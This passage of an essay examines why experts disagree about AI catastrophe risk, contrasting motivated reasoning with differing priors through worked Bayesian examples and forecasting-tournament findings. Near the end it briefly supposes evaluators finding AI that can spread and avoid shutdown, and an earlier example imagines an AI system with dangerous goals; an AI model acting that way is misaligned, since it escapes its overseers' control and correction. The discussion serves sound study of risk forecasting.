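The lottery encourages honesty, but luck mostly decides who wins. If the experts at 3% and 0.38% enter and no catastrophe happens, their chances of winning are 49.96% and 50.04% respectively. Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for every question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version is guaranteed to encourage honesty only if the outcome of one question wouldn't change a forecaster's mind about another, and questions about AI are rarely that separate. For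 example, anyone surprised by AI's mathematical ability in 2025 would probably have revised their forecasts for programming too.

### Motivated reasoning

Risk aversion, reputation and prizes all make what experts report differ from what they believe. The lack of agreement in the 2022 tournament also raises doubts about how experts form their beliefs. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback was only a remote prospect. This would make them *boundedly rational*, meaning that they had limited time and attention and took shortcuts instead of patiently weighing clues about the distant future as Bayesians would. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned that slow feedback made existential risk a hard subject for forecasting contests.

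Selective reading can widen a disagreement quickly. Suppose Ann, at 10%, and Bob, at 40%, read the same ten articles about AI risk. Five should each double the odds of a catastrophe and five should each halve them, so a fair reader would end where they began. But Ann rejects two of the alarming articles, and Bob rejects two of the reassuring ones. Ann falls to 2.7% and Bob rises to 73%, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 70.

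As evidence, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where forecasts would soon be checked against events. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be, as if they did not realise how unusual their own views were.

Neither finding is conclusive. Someone who expects danger only from AI far more capable than today's will give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. People can also overestimate how many others share their opinion even if they did not choose their evidence selectively. Both findings concern the worried participants, but the sceptics moved just as little. If the long wait for feedback is the cause, the two sides should have converged more on questions for 2024 than on the same kinds of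 question for 2100. The tournament's records could show whether they did.

Carvalho and Larson's Proposition 3 still holds under motivated reasoning, because a strictly proper score rewards people for reporting their beliefs, however they formed them. A biased expert who wants a high expected score will still rank colleagues by closeness. But motivated reasoning makes closeness a worse sign of competence. Giving more weight to people who already agree with you is close to a definition of confirmation bias, and distance-weighted updating does this by formula. The main difference from the human version is that epsilon always makes the two sides agree in the end.

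### Different starting points

The rival explanation is that both sides reasoned fairly well from different priors. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a researcher who worked on cognitive biases before AI alignment, lists differing priors among the main causes of confirmation bias and calls several of those causes at least partly rational.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that a new AI system has dangerous goals, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. Both know of a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The test flags the new system. By Bayes' rule, Ann's estimate rises to 15% and Bob's to 92%. Ann concludes that the result is probably a false alarm, and Bob concludes that it is almost certainly real. Bob may think Ann is dismissing bad news, and Ann may think Bob is overreacting, but they agree on how good the test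 is and neither has made a mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project fits this explanation fairly well. The sceptics worked hard, each side understood the other's case, and they started from different historical comparisons. People who only wanted to protect their opinions might have put in less effort. But people can also study an argument closely to find its flaws, and a prior can come from years of selective reading.

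In both accounts, a wide spread accurately reflects what people believe, but an average of those beliefs would mean different things. If Ann and Bob have each misread the same evidence in opposite directions, their errors may partly cancel, and an average could be closer to the truth than either of their estimates. If they started from different priors, there may be no such errors to cancel, and the average is only a compromise between two views of how the world works. Distance-weighted updating would produce the same number in both cases.

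One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask experts in advance how a specific finding would change their forecasts, then check whether it does. In 2023, for example, the sceptics expected to move from 0.1% to about 1% if METR or a similar group found AI that could spread and avoid shutdown. If evaluators reported exactly that and the sceptics stayed at 0.1%, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation. Moving to 1% would match their prediction and still leave them far below the concerned group's 20%.
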